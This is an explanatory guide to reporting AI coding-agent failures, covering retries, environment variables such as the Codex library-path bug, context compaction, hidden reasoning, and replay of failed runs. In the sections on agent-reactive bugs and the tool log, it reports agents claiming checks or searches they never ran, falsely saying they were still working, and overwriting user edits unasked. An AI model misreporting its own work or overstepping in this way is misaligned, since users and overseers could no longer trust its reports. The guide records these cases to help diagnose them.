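A count such as "failed 3 times in 10 tries" is worth asking for because it helps the lab decide how many runs to plan. Ten tries give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. But if the true rate were 2%, the chance of three or more failures in ten tries would be less than one in a thousand. Even at 7%, the low end of the interval, the lab would have a 95% chance of seeing the failure within 42 runs.

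The user should keep the original failure separate from the retries, because that failure is why they started counting. If a task failed once and then failed in two of nine retries, the fairer estimate is two in nine, not three in ten. Each retry should begin in a new conversation with the original files restored. Otherwise the agent may see its earlier mistake or find the work half done, and the retry would not repeat the same task.

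Users shouldn't repeat a task that sends real emails or spends real money just to get a better estimate of how often it fails. For such a task, "happened once, not retried" is a good answer.

### What the user should record

Because runs vary in these ways, a report needs five details that a user might not think to include:

- The exact model name. "GPT-6" could mean any of several models, and even GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol accept different settings.
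- The time of the failure, with the time zone. The lab can then check whether it had changed its configuration or had a fault in its serving infrastructure. "Around nine" could refer to moments many hours apart, depending on where the user lives.
- The request or session ID. With it, the lab can look for its own record of the run, including which hardware handled the request, instead of searching through everything it served at about that time.
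- The settings, including any the user left at their defaults. Anthropic notes that effort defaults to "high" on Claude Fable 5.2 but "medium" on Claude Opus 5.5, so someone who switches models without touching the setting also changes the effort level.
- The number of attempts and the number of failures, with a note on whether each attempt started afresh.

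## Which versions, settings and surroundings must be recorded?

Even with the right model, the exact request and enough re-runs, a lab may never reproduce a failure that depends on the user's computer. The lab also needs a record of what surrounded the model: the harness and its settings, the tools, the machine, the project's files, and the websites and accounts the run used. One Codex bug lasted more than three months, and the crucial detail was a pair of environment variables.

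### The Codex library-path bug

Environment variables are named values that a program normally passes to any program it starts. LD_LIBRARY_PATH, for example, lists extra folders where Linux should look for shared libraries, which are files of code that several programs use. DYLD_LIBRARY_PATH does the same on macOS. Some scientific software needs these variables to find fast mathematics libraries or the libraries that let it run on a GPU.

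On 30 September 2025, OpenAI merged a security measure into Codex that deleted these variables as the program started, so the commands that the agent ran didn't receive them either. The measure shipped the next day in version 0.43.0. Fitch explains in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that programs usually kept running, but used a slower library or did their calculations on the main processor instead of the GPU. Users noticed only that "Codex feels slow".

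The cause was hard to find. The code ran before Codex began logging, and it gave no warning. A user who checked the variable in their own terminal would see the correct value. Only some software setups needed the variables. OpenAI had left the measure out of debug builds, the versions that developers compile for their own testing, so an engineer using one would not have reproduced the slowdown. An OpenAI investigation that October into complaints about Codex didn't find the cause.

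On 8 January 2026, Fitch filed a report, issue 8945, that identified the change responsible and included a minimal test and benchmarks. The test was a one-line Python program that prints the two variables. In the user's terminal it printed their values, but through Codex it printed nothing. A calculation that relied on a fast mathematics library took about 2.71 seconds with the bug and 0.239 seconds without it, a factor of 11.3. OpenAI merged a fix the next day. (The timestamp in *Agent IDE*, a public copy of the code, is 21:19 on 8 January in California, which was already 9 January in UTC.)

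Most of this account comes from Fitch, but OpenAI confirmed the main points. In its release notes for version 0.80.0, reproduced in full on NewReleases, OpenAI attributes "10x+ performance regressions" to the missing variables and thanks Fitch for the investigation. It cites Fitch's report as its source, so that figure probably isn't a separate measurement. In the description of the fix, *Remove existing process hardening from Codex CLI*, Bolin explains that OpenAI had added the measure as a precaution, not because of a known security problem. Bolin also cites an earlier issue about the same variables. Fitch reports that GPU work ran 100 to 300 times slower but doesn't give the timings, so that range is much less certain.

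Fitch's report was easy to check because it replaced "slow" with a yes-or-no question about whether a program receives the same variables inside Codex as outside. The answer doesn't depend on the model's wording, so a maintainer needs only one run instead of dozens. The report also included the version number, which identified a release build, the name of the change, which showed OpenAI where to look, and a benchmark, which showed why the problem mattered.

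The comparison with the terminal also mattered because other software removes these variables too. *Why does DYLD_LIBRARY_PATH keep disappearing!?* gives an example in which Apple's copy of Python doesn't receive DYLD_LIBRARY_PATH, but a copy installed with the package manager Homebrew does. A Mac user who ran the test only inside Codex, with Apple's Python, could have blamed Codex for something macOS does. A report like this therefore also needs the operating system and the full path of the program.

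The same security measure had caused a more obvious bug in December 2025. Codex crashed on startup if the name of any environment variable contained characters it couldn't decode. *Pre-main hardening logic must tolerate non-UTF-8 env vars*, which describes the fix, includes a single command that reproduces the crash by setting a variable called RÖDBURK, and a stack trace that points to the faulty code. OpenAI fixed the crash, but Codex continued to delete the library paths for another month.

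### How often are the surroundings at fault?

In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They began with 6,051 closed reports that the three projects had labelled as bugs, and kept 3,864 after removing duplicates, test entries, obsolete reports and reports caused by user error.

Two researchers made these decisions independently. Their agreement was 0.82, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Three researchers then developed categories from 600 reports, 200 for each tool, and applied them to the rest. They assigned each root cause by reading the report, its discussion and any logs or error messages.

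| Root cause | Share of bugs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Integration with APIs and other services | 21.4% | Rejected requests, expired keys, network proxies |
| Configuration and setup | 15.9% | Wrong folders, missing environment variables |
| User interface | 11.1% | Display errors, keyboard shortcuts |
| Environment and platform | 10.5% | Operating system, command shell, software versions |
| Model behaviour | 10.0% | Ignored instructions, wrong output |
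| Everything else | 31.1% | Memory limits, lost session state, file handling |

Integration, configuration and environment together account for 48% of the bugs. Environment variables alone account for 3.3%, or 127 bugs.

The model may cause more than one failure in ten. Zhang and colleagues point out that people report problems that stop their work and often tolerate or correct poor output. The researchers also generally counted a wrong answer as a bug only if the tool gave it consistently. The share for model behaviour was 15% in Codex and 7% in Claude Code, but that difference may be due as much to how each project labels its reports as to the models.

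The study may also understate how often a lab needs to know the user's settings, because the researchers excluded users' own configuration mistakes, which a lab could recognise quickly from a list of settings. They didn't reproduce any of the bugs, so the root causes are unconfirmed judgements based on what people wrote.

### The harness, its settings and its tools

A report should include the current harness version and, for a resumed conversation, the version that started it. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code describes a change on 4 November 2026 that affects conversations begun on version 2.1.286 or earlier. When a user resumes one, Claude Code may now drop the model's earlier reasoning. The agent could then seem to forget why it had chosen an approach, and a lab that knew only the current version would probably test a new conversation and find nothing wrong.

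Two people with the same version can still have different feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a product on or off. Claude Code fetches its flags from Anthropic's server. Since 6 November 2026, users have been able to turn off this fetching, so that every flag takes its built-in value. This is a quick way to test whether a flag is involved, but it can remove one failure and introduce another. In auto mode, software checks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. When fetching is off, Claude Code asks about or denies any action that the server can't check. Codex allows a cleaner test because users can turn a single flag on or off for one run, as OpenAI's *Command line options* explains.

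Instructions can fail to reach the model even when the file that contains them is in the right place. Codex's code-review command starts a subagent, a helper agent with its own context. Version 0.80.0 fixed a bug that had kept the project's instructions from reaching that subagent. Suppose a team had written "flag any change that has no test" in its instruction file, and a review then let such a change through. A lab looking at a copy of the file would conclude that the model had ignored the rule, though the model had never received it.

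A better record is the input that the harness prepared for the model. OpenAI's command reference for Codex lists an experimental command, `codex debug prompt-input`, that prints this input as structured text. The output can't include the system message that OpenAI's server adds. If the lab already has the instruction file, the user can instead send a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. A matching hash shows that the two files are identical, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it.

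The values in a settings file may also differ from the ones the harness used. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* explains that Codex reads every project settings file between the project's main folder and the folder where the user started it. If two files set different values, Codex uses the one nearer the starting folder. It ignores all of these files if the user hasn't marked the project as trusted. Two colleagues with identical files can therefore get different behaviour because one of them started Codex in a subfolder. A user can avoid this confusion by running `/debug-config`, which prints the final settings combined from every source, including any that an administrator has locked, according to *Codex CLI Log Files and Debug Tracing* (2026).

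Permission settings can make working code look broken. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation explains that the agent has no network access by default. When OpenAI used Codex to work on Codex itself, a test failed with the message "Operation not permitted" only because Codex had blocked the network, as an engineer describes in *Experimental env var: CODEX_SANDBOX_NETWORK_DISABLED*. An agent that trusted this result might rewrite correct code. The user would then run the same test in a terminal, with network access, and see it pass.

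The model and effort level in use may also differ from what the user chose. Since 3 November 2026, a Claude Code subagent running on a different model from the main agent has used its model's own effort level instead of the session's. A report of "Effort: high" may therefore describe the main agent but not the subagent that made the mistake. On 9 November, Anthropic began moving users who had saved Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, its newest Fable model. Pro and Max accounts moved immediately, but Team and Enterprise accounts moved only once the organisation allowed it. Users should therefore copy the model name from the session instead of relying on memory.

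Tools also change. On 6 November 2026, Anthropic removed two Claude Code browser tools that listed and started the user's saved shortcuts. A request such as "run my expenses shortcut" could work before an update and fail after it, even with the same model and files.

A tool's output can also change while its name stays the same. Until 3 November, when Claude Code reread a file that hadn't changed, it got a short note saying so instead of the contents. This saved space, but it could have caused trouble if compaction had removed the contents from the context since the first read.

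Tools from outside servers need a fuller record. The model chooses between tools partly by reading their descriptions, and a server's operator can reword a description without changing the version number. The simplest reliable record is a saved copy of the tool list the server sent, including the descriptions and the arguments each tool accepts.

### The user's machine and files

In November 2025, Codex no longer started for some Linux users because OpenAI had tied it to one version of a basic system library. OpenAI reversed the change in the next release, as NewReleases' *github openai/codex rust-v0.55.0* records. In another case from Zhang and colleagues' collection, Claude Code failed on Ubuntu with the error "node: bad option" because the user had an unsupported version of Node.js, the software that runs it. A lab would not see the first failure on a different operating system, or the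 second with a newer version of Node.js.

Codex can collect many of these details itself. According to *codex doctor* (2026), the command `codex doctor --json` produces a report on the installation, settings and connections, and removes credentials so that users can attach it to a public bug report. But the report describes the setup when the command is run, so a user who updates their software after a failure and then runs the command will not capture the setup that failed. For the same reason, users should send feedback from within a broken session before restarting it.

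If a failure seems to depend on particular libraries, the user or their employer can save a container image, which packages programs, libraries and files so they run the same way on another computer. An image doesn't include the core of the operating system or the GPU's drivers. Even with an image, the lab couldn't have reproduced Fitch's bug without setting LD_LIBRARY_PATH to the same folders.

Harnesses also filter environment variables on purpose. Codex has a filter that hides variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN from the commands it runs. A script that reads a password from such a variable may work in the terminal but fail when the agent runs it. To find this kind of problem, the lab needs only the names of the variables that are set in the terminal but missing when the agent runs commands, so the user can keep the values private.

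Most programmers use Git, which saves versions of a project's files as "commits" and gives each one an ID. A commit ID is short and exact, but it doesn't cover anything the user hasn't committed. Codex, for example, can work in a separate copy of a project called a worktree, and OpenAI's *Troubleshooting* page warns that code may not run there because the copy contains only files that are checked into Git. A lab that downloads a commit would be missing the same files.

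A full record of the files therefore has three parts:

- The commit ID.
- A diff, which lists every edit since that commit. `git diff HEAD` produces one, but it omits new files that Git isn't tracking yet.
- Copies of any untracked or ignored files that the run used, such as local settings, or at least a list of them.

The project itself may trigger the failure. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, Claude Code ran out of memory and crashed in one particular codebase. A lab that tried the same request on a small test project would probably have seen nothing unusual.

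### What a snapshot can and can't preserve

In principle, a snapshot can include everything on the user's machine and any database the user controls. But if people are still using the database, the snapshot needs to capture it at the same moment as the files. Otherwise it may combine files from before the run with database records from after it.

A user can't save the state of other people's systems, such as a shop's stock list, a search engine's index or the counter that made Wikipedia refuse a repeated request. They also can't recover the plan, permissions and remaining usage their own account had when the agent failed. Keys and logins expire, so even a rerun with a perfect copy of the user's files may fail a week later for a new reason. In Zhang and colleagues' study, missing, expired or wrongly configured keys and logins caused 6.3% of the bugs.

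For these systems, the best available record is the saved response the run received, with its time and any error code. This record shows what the model read, but it is less useful for a live re-run, because the agent may search for a different phrase or open a different page, and those responses were not saved.

| Layer | Cheapest useful record | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Harness and feature flags | Version number and list of flags | Flags that changed after the run |
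| Instructions | The input the harness prepared, or a hash of each file | The server's own system message |
| Settings and permissions | Final combined settings | Changes the user made during the run |
| Tools and connectors | Versions and the saved tool list | Changes inside an outside server |
| Operating system and libraries | Diagnostic report, or a container image | Drivers and the core of the system |
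| Environment variables | Names present inside and outside the agent | Values |
| Project files | Commit ID, diff and untracked files | Ignored files, unless the user adds them |
| Websites, databases and accounts | Saved responses with times | Answers to requests the run didn't make |

A report should describe the state both before and after the run. The lab starts a re-run from the earlier state and uses the later one to recognise the failure. The difference between the two also shows what changed during the run. If a user sends only the final files, the lab can't tell whether the agent deleted a function or the function never existed.

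Agents also change their surroundings as they work. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a failing test. The agent installs a newer version of a library, edits a settings file and reports success, but the program now crashes elsewhere. A diagnostic report made after the run would list the new version. A lab that installed that version would start with the agent's change already in place, so the original test might pass immediately and leave the agent nothing to repair.

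The report must still include the final state, because the agent's closing message may not match it. The AppWorld replays also showed that output can match even when the databases differ.

Users usually discover a failure after the earlier state is gone, so the harness is better placed to record it. Codex can log the model, reasoning settings and permissions at the start of each conversation, although OpenAI leaves this logging off by default. A harness could also save the commit ID and the diff at that point, and both are usually small. If the harness doesn't save them, a user can make a commit or copy the project folder before giving an agent a long task.

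## What does the visible transcript leave out?

A perfect copy of the user's files shows a lab what the agent could have read, but not what the model had received when it went wrong. Users usually judge that from the transcript, the record of the run that the product displays or saves. But the model works from the context, which the harness can add to, shorten or partly replace at any step. On a long task, the transcript and the context can differ substantially.

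### How the transcript and the context come apart

The context contains messages the user never wrote, and Codex labels some of them as the user's. Bolin explains that every item in a Codex context has a role: system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority. Codex gives the "user" role to the user's standing instructions and to its own note about the working directory, and it adds another "user" message if the directory changes during a conversation. An engineer who assumed the user had typed every such message would misread the session.

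Some harnesses also load memory files, which are notes that an agent saved in an earlier conversation. If an agent wrote "skip the slow tests" during a hurried repair in March, it might skip them again in June for a reason that doesn't appear in June's transcript. The lab needs the memory file as it was before the run, since the agent may rewrite it while working.

The tool results a user sees can also differ from those the model received. A harness may shorten a long result before passing it to the model. If a test prints 5,000 lines and the harness keeps only the beginning and the end, the model never receives an error on line 2,400, even though the user would see it by running the same test in a terminal. The screen also sometimes collapses output that the model received in full.

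A harness can drop even the user's message. In a Gemini-CLI case that Chen and colleagues describe, the model sometimes returned an empty response, often after reading a large set of files. The harness then silently dropped the user's latest message and continued. Google later changed the harness to retry the request and show an error if the retries failed.

A subagent has its own context, which the main conversation may not show. In Codex issue 13491, the main agent started a subagent with a copy of the main agent's history, followed by a note that the next message was the subagent's task. The subagent treated the inherited history as its instructions and tried to start subagents of its own. To diagnose this, an engineer needs the subagent's context as well as the main agent's request. Anthropic's *Data usage* treats the main transcript, the subagent transcripts and the raw session log as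 separate items, so a user who copies only the main conversation may leave out the part that failed.

### What compaction removes

Compaction causes the largest break between transcript and context. In an early version of Codex, the user typed a command to have the model replace the earlier conversation with a summary. Codex now compacts automatically once the conversation passes a size limit. The new context includes an encrypted item that OpenAI calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable".

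OpenAI's documentation, as quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, says that compaction keeps the user's messages word for word and puts the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning into a single encrypted item. Users can read what they asked for, but they can't check whether the compacted context mentions a file the agent edited earlier. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* shows the same kind of encrypted item.

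Compaction loses detail because it replaces earlier context with a shorter version. Duke University's *Managing Context in Coding Agent Conversations* warns that a summary may lose exact file names, column names or code details. The agent can usually look these up again, but it may not do so if the summary also omits that there is something to look up.

### One long session, step by step

In Codex issue 5957, the case mentioned earlier, compaction made the agent lose track of its edits. The user wanted Codex to keep editing a Java project until the task was complete.

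| Step | What the user sees | What the model receives | Saved item that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent edits several files | The edits, in the conversation and on disk | The request, the earlier steps and the result of each edit | Tool-call log and a diff of the project |
| 2. The harness compacts the context | The earlier conversation, still available to read | A short summary that omits the edits | The summary, with the time of compaction |
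| 3. The agent continues | A new plan, as if work had not begun | The summary, with no record of the edits | The first model output after compaction |
| 4. The agent stops and waits | No crash or warning | Nothing more until the user replies | A final diff, which still contains the edits |

The summary reveals the likely cause. The diff shows that the edits exist and the log shows that the agent made them, but only the summary shows that the model no longer had a record of them. If the summary had listed the edits, the lab would have to look for another cause, perhaps that the model overlooked part of its context. In a Codex session today, the summary would be inside the encrypted item, so the user could save it but not read it.

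Users still report agents failing after compaction. The forum post *Automatic compaction does not trigger task-state recovery* describes Codex losing track of completed work after compaction, then recovering when told to review what it had done. The files were intact and the agent could reconstruct its progress from them, which is consistent with information missing from its context. In another post, *Codex agent stuck in infinite read/search loop ("Context automatically compacted") on macOS*, an agent spent over three hours reading the same files after each compaction without editing any. Switching models didn't help. Neither post confirms the cause, but both failures would be hard to investigate from the agent's last message alone.

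Asking the agent to re-read its work is a reasonable way to fix a session like this, but it also gives the model the information it was missing, so the user should copy the session first.

### Reasoning that users can't read

The main commercial providers return at most a summary of an agent's reasoning, which is where a user would look to find out why the agent did something.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw reasoning. A different model writes a summary of it, which the model doing the task never receives. On Anthropic's current models, even the summary is missing unless the developer asks for it. Each block of reasoning also carries a "signature", an encrypted copy of the full text. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for the reasoning in Claude Code's local logs and finding a 600-character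 signature but no text.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, written when GPT-5.5 was the recommended model, describes a similar arrangement in which developers can request a summary and an encrypted copy of the reasoning, but not the raw text. The summary may also fail to arrive, as JD42 reports in the forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*. According to *Gemini thinking*, Google's interface attaches an encrypted signature to every step of reasoning, with a summary that may be empty.

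The encrypted blocks are still worth saving because the provider's servers can decrypt them, but they are much less useful to anyone else. Blocks from Claude Fable 5.2 and several other recent models work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it, so an outside consultant couldn't simply continue the session from their own account.

Reasoning can also disappear from the context while the transcript stays the same. The bug that cleared Claude Code's reasoning in March 2026 didn't show in the conversation. Switching from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 during a conversation also drops the earlier reasoning without any error, because Opus can't read Fable's reasoning. Switching from Opus to Fable on Anthropic's own interface keeps it. A report should therefore include where in the session the user changed models, as well as which model was running at the end.

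### Bugs that depend on what the model wrote

Chen and colleagues study bugs they call "agent-reactive". Neither the model's output nor the harness's code is enough to explain such a bug, so these bugs are a good test of what a report needs to contain.

The researchers started with 32,373 issues from the public trackers of Codex, Gemini-CLI, and the agent frameworks LangChain and CrewAI. Keyword filters removed feature requests and questions, leaving 18,161 bugs, and then removed bugs whose steps never reached a model, leaving 11,288. Of these, 3,037 had enough discussion or a linked code change to analyse. Two researchers each spent about 150 hours reading those and found 255 that depended on a specific model response.

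That is 8.4% of the issues they read, not of all agent failures. People can't report a silent error they never noticed, and the filter for discussion may have favoured puzzling or common bugs. The researchers also divided most of the reading, so one person made the first judgement on most issues, and they discussed the uncertain ones.

By symptom, the 255 bugs comprised 108 silent errors, 71 crashes, 34 error messages in place of normal output, 33 retry loops and 9 hangs. Eight kinds of trigger led to them:

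| Trigger | Bugs | Silent errors | Harness fix merged | Developer blamed the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model ignores an instruction | 67 | 54 | 11 | 22 |
| It gives a tool an unexpected value | 62 | 9 | 22 | 5 |
| Its message doesn't fit the format the harness expects | 49 | 19 | 18 | 5 |
| It takes a valid action that the harness can't manage | 23 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| It states something false about what it did or found | 20 | 18 | 1 | 5 |
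| It returns an empty response | 12 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The context grows too long | 11 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| It uses a tool or argument name that doesn't exist | 11 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Ignored instructions and false statements produced two thirds of the silent errors (72 of 108). In both cases, the model can return fluent, well-formed text that triggers no error in the harness. A wrong tool name, by contrast, usually causes a crash or a visible error.

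Sensible behaviour by the model can trigger a failure. In Codex issue 4337, the model ran an ordinary command that started a second process and then timed out. The harness stopped the main process but not the second one, which kept an output channel open. Codex stayed in its "working" state while it waited for that channel to close, and a better model would not have prevented this.

An overlong context can also crash an agent visibly in one run and cause a silent error in another. In a CrewAI case, a user asked for one database record and the agent retrieved ten thousand. The next request exceeded the context limit, and the agent crashed. In issue 5957, the context also grew too long, but compaction turned the problem into a silent error.

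### Why these bugs are hard to reproduce

To reproduce such a bug live, the lab needs the model to produce the trigger again. Chen and colleagues explain that this may depend on a long context, the state of the files, the model version and a particular sequence of earlier responses. In CrewAI issue 668, the model wrote a question for another agent but didn't specify which one, and the user got a raw Python error. Workarounds from the discussion helped some users but not others.

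Sometimes the session history triggers the failure. Gemini-CLI issue 13292 describes a long session that stopped with an error about a mismatch between the number of tool calls and the number of tool results. Every later message produced the same error. A fresh conversation would not contain the mismatch, so it would probably work. A screenshot would show the error but not which call lacked a result, which an engineer could find in the raw session.

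The failure in issue 5957 is also harder to detect automatically than a crash. A test has to compare the agent's new plan with the edits already on disk, because without a record of those edits, the plan looks like a normal start to a task.

### Where does the fix belong?

Users and developers disagree about blame less than the earlier figures suggest. Most users who took a side wanted a change to the harness, but developers responded to those users by blaming the model in only 19 of the 255 cases. Far more often, nobody reached a clear decision. Users submitted code for the harness in 114 cases. Developers merged it in 43 and attributed the problem to the model in four, and the other 67 had no clear outcome.

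Users and developers openly disagreed most often about ignored instructions. In Codex issue 5807, the agent overwrote a user's changes to a file without asking. The user suggested that Codex record the file's version and check it before applying an edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". In issue 10828, the agent said it was still working when its turn had already ended. A user asked for a notice whenever a run stopped unexpectedly, but the developer thought little could be done apart from further training.

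Both sides in issue 10828 may be right. Training could make the false statement rarer, and a notice from the harness would let the user spot it when it still happened. The notice, which the user proposed, seems stronger here because the harness already detects when the turn has ended and doesn't have to check whether the statement is true.

The merged fixes mostly deal with things software can check. One makes Gemini-CLI reject a file-read request when the model gives no path. Another lets LangChain accept "Not relevant (NO)" as a "no". Only one of the 20 cases involving false statements ended in a merged harness fix. Chen and colleagues suggest tests that compare an agent's claims with the record of its actions, which could catch some of the rest.

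What the lab needs from the report depends on the kind of fix. An engineer can test whether the harness rejects a missing path by giving it the model's recorded output, without getting the model to repeat its mistake. To find out why the model left out the path, the engineer needs the context that came before that output. The user can't know which fix the lab will choose, so the report should include both the output and the context where possible.

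### Why the tool log outranks the agent's account

In Codex issue 6562, the agent reported browser checks that never took place. It said it had started a web project, opened the browser's developer tools, cleared the network log and inspected the data in a request, but neither the tool log nor the user's permission settings supported this. In a CrewAI case, an agent with a web search tool returned what looked like search results, but the tool had never run.

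An agent's description of its actions is also model output, and the model can write "I ran the tests" whether or not it did. The harness writes the tool log when it carries out a call, so if the description and the log disagree about whether a call took place, the log is much better evidence.

A missing log entry means little if the log doesn't cover that tool. Bolin's example context includes a web search tool that OpenAI's server provides, so a log of commands run on the user's computer wouldn't cover it. In issue 6562, the permission settings made the case stronger because they didn't depend on the log. An entry also shows only that a tool ran and what it returned, so if the agent ran the wrong test and it passed, the log would still show a pass.

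For the same reason, an agent's explanation of what went wrong is only a hypothesis. The model writes it from its current context, which may lack the earlier reasoning, the original tool results or, as in issue 5957, the edits themselves. If asked why it had abandoned its work, that agent might well have replied that it hadn't started. Asking for the reasoning directly may also fail, since Anthropic says that several recent models may refuse to reveal internal reasoning in an answer.

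An agent's explanation of its own behavior is a hypothesis, but it can still be useful. If an agent says it changed a setting because a command failed, an engineer can look for the failed command. The user should save the session before asking for an explanation, because the question adds to the context and could trigger another compaction.

### Send the whole session, and save it early

People tend to shorten a long session to the part where things went wrong. In issue 5957, that excerpt would include the new plan and the pause after it, which look like an agent starting a task and waiting for approval, but not the edits or the compaction. A lab that gave the model only this excerpt would also be testing it with a short context, although the failure depended on a long one.

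On Anthropic's newest models, trimming can also cause the server to reject a request, because changing an earlier message invalidates the reasoning blocks that follow it. A user who wants to send a shorter version should therefore edit a copy.

A screenshot is useful for reporting a display error or showing exactly what the user saw. For most other failures, it is a poor substitute for the raw session, which can include tool arguments, full results, times, identifiers, compaction items and encrypted reasoning. Engineers can also search the raw session and feed parts of it into a test. The raw session still lacks some information, such as the server's own system message, so the report needs the session ID too.

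The raw session may not exist for long. Anthropic says Claude Code keeps session transcripts on the user's computer, in `~/.claude/projects/`, for 30 days by default, though users can change this with the `cleanupPeriodDays` setting. People often notice silent errors late, and someone who discovers in June that an agent deleted a calculation in April may find the transcript gone. Copying the session folder after any important run, even one that appears to have succeeded, avoids this.

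## How does a lab replay a failure and test its cause?

A lab that has the raw session and the starting files can replay the run and change one thing to see whether the failure goes away. This takes more work than reading the session, but reading is an unreliable way to find the cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best language-model judges identified the responsible step only about 14% of the time on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs.

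### How replay works

SymTrace, the tool that Luan and colleagues built for their experiments, works like this:

1. During the original run, it saves the task, the starting state and the settings. It also saves every request to the model or a tool, the answer that came back, and the order of events.
2. To replay the run, it restarts the same code from the same starting state.
3. Each time the code makes a request, SymTrace compares the request's position and content with the next one in the record.
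4. If they match, the code receives the recorded answer without contacting the model or tool.
5. If they don't match, the replay stops and reports the first difference.
6. At a step the engineer chose in advance, SymTrace stops supplying recorded answers. The engineer can change something there, and the run continues live.

The record also needs anything else that can vary, such as messages the user typed during the run, the time on the clock, and the order in which parallel tasks finished. Luan and colleagues give four conditions for a faithful replay:

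- The task, starting state, code and settings are the same as in the original run.
- The code between requests is deterministic, so the same state and the same answer always lead to the same next request.
- The record contains every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run.
- The replay returns a recorded answer only after checking the request, and it checks each replayed step against a hash of the original.

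The third condition is probably the hardest to meet. Claude Code's March 2026 change, for example, depended on whether the user had been away for more than an hour, so a replay without the original times could take a different path through that code.

Replaying recorded answers also doesn't repeat an action's effects. Suppose an agent created a calendar event in step 3, and the lab replays the first four steps and runs the fifth live. The event is in the record but not in the calendar, so step 5 may fail in a way the user never saw. Before running step 5, the lab has to restore the event or repeat the action in a test calendar.

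Engineers need to decide in advance what happens when a request during replay doesn't match the recording. Khatchadourian points out in *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) that a fixed list of responses isn't enough if the agent makes different requests. A tool could switch to live execution, but the engineer would have to treat everything after the switch as a new run. NovaFabric, an open-source run recorder, stops its replay at any divergence. Its developer, Seyedkazemi Ardebili, describes running the agent again as "a new experiment, not a reproduction" (*NovaFabric*, 2026).

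Chronicle, the replay tool from the trading example, is less strict. It returns the third recorded answer for the third call to a tool, and raises an error only if the number of calls changes. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that it would miss calls that came in a different order. But a rule that rejects every difference would be too strict, because the order of the fields in a request usually doesn't matter, though a changed account number usually does.

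### One failure, run again in three ways

In the trading incident, the model wrote an order for 1,000 shares instead of $1,000 of stock, a tool placed it, and the model wrote a closing message. A lab could run this again in three ways:

| Method | What runs live | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | Only the ordinary code between requests | Which order the model wrote and what the code did with it | Whether a changed tool would have blocked the order |
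| Replay up to the order, then live | The order tool and the closing message | Whether a cap on order size blocks this order | How often the model misreads the amount |
| Complete live re-run | Everything | How often the model misreads the amount | Whether the cap works, if the mistake doesn't recur |

A full replay can't test a fix to the order tool because it never runs the tool. It returns the recorded sale whether or not the new code has a cap. Chawla and Koul tested this on all six of their incidents, which also included a refund based on an order number and the deletion of a production file. They ran both replays with the faulty tool, a fixed tool and a tool with a harmless edit. In every incident, the full replay failed all three versions, while the partial replay failed only the faulty one.

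They then made 192 small changes to the fixed tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", to check whether the tests would detect them. The partial replays detected 51 and the full replays detected none. Of the 141 changes that the partial replays missed, 110 made no difference on the recorded input, and 31 altered details that the tests were designed to ignore. None of the missed changes allowed the unsafe action.

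This is good evidence that the method works as designed, but the researchers wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together, and simulated the model. Each recording also tests only one input, and a cap that blocks an order for 1,000 shares might still allow two orders for 500 each.

Recording added about 23 microseconds per call, which is negligible when a model call takes seconds. Each call took up at most 1.44 KB, although a long coding session would need far more. When part of a replay runs live, the lab should use a test account, or the order tool might sell real shares.

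With a real model, partial replay works better when more of the run comes from the record. Luan and colleagues' overall recurrence rates of 68% for restarts and 81% for partial replays conceal a large difference between short and long prefixes:

| Recorded steps reused | Gain in recurrence over a full restart |
|---|---|
| 2–3 | 9.8 percentage points |
| 4–8 | 17.8 percentage points |
| 9 or more | 25.7 percentage points |

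In 71% of the cases, the replay reused only two or three steps, so the average probably understates the benefit for long tasks. The live part still varied. In one case, three attempts from identical histories produced three different unsupported answers.

### How close does a replay have to be?

A replay can match the original run on every check and still behave differently once it continues. Liu and Lu found an example when they replayed one of their AppWorld runs twice, once with its declared settings and once with the random-number generator reset before each step. Both replays matched the original's printed output, database changes and test verdict.

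The researchers then added the same request for a password-reset code to each replay. Both replays printed the same response, but their databases now held different codes because the random-number generators were at different points. When they set both generators to the same point before the request, the codes matched.

The agent in this run had also logged in 20 times. Each login produced a different access token under the declared settings, but the same token when the generator was reset before each step. Liu and Lu added a short program that logged out and then tried to create a playlist with the first token. This worked under the declared settings, but with the resets, logging out had cancelled the token and the service rejected the request. The earlier checks had missed this difference because the original program printed only its first token.

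With the declared settings, all 41 runs with at most one login passed the full set of checks, but only 1 of the 30 runs with more logins did. Resetting the generator raised that to 27 of 30. The runs with more logins also tended to be longer and to use more apps, so logins may not be the only reason for the mismatches.

Labs can also make this mistake when they restore a saved copy of a run instead of replaying it from the start. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 mid-run states from a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state, continued with a fixed script instead of a model, and compared the result with the original continuation. Of the 24 continuations, 9 differed when the tool failure rate was 5%, and 20 differed when it was 20%.

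Five copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the error. The saved states had omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved and restored that position too, all 24 continuations matched the original. The final grade was the same even without this correction, because the script retried each tool until it succeeded. We don't know how much such differences would affect a real agent.

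It may be impossible to reproduce a hosted model's output exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests to a hosted model with the same seed and reproduced none of four responses, but they reproduced 34 of 34 on a server they controlled. Four is a small sample, but the result fits what we know about batches and rounding.

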